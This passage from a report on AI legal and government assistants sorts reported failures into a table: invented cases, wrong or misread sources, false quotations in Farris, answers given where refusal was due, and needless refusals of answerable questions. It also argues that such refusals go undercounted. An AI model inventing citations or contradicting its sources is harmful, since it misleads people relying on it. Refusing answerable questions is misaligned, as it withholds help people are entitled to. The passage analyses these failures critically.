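In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok use and distribute Canadian journalism, including which news organisations their answers cite. Seo and colleagues' test of search models, described earlier, counted unsupported citations, while the EBU counted whole answers, so comparing their results can't show a trend.

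### Which step failed?

Sorting the cases by failure separates those that code could have prevented from those that depend on judgement:

| Failure | Examples | Could code alone prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No source supplied | Invented cases from general chatbots | Yes, by looking up each case |
| Wrong source retrieved | Lexis+ AI on the judge who never existed, Westlaw's survey on Alaska | No, the link leads to a real document |
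| Real source misread | Westlaw on *Robers*, MyCity on tips, the brief in *Farris* on *Washington* | No |
| Answer given where refusal was due | Lexis+ AI on the same judge, possibly MyCity on cash | Only if the search returns nothing at all |
| Useful answer refused | Possibly some of the questions that Ask Practical Law AI and GOV.UK Chat left unanswered | No |

The false quotations in *Farris* belong in a separate category because the sources were real and only the quoted words were invented. Code could have prevented those too. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page but gave an answer that contradicted it. We don't know whether the software used that page to write the answer, so we can't say that it misread the source.

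The entries for useful answers refused are uncertain because a refusal is wrong only if the available sources contain the answer, and outsiders usually can't search a product's collection to check. Needless refusals also attract less attention. A false answer about bereavement fares led to a tribunal case, and false answers about cash and tips made the news, but someone who gets no answer will usually look elsewhere. Court rulings and news reports therefore make false answers look more common, relative to needless refusals, than they are. Tests such as the one by Magesh and colleagues avoid this bias because they record what a product does with every question, including the ones it doesn't answer.
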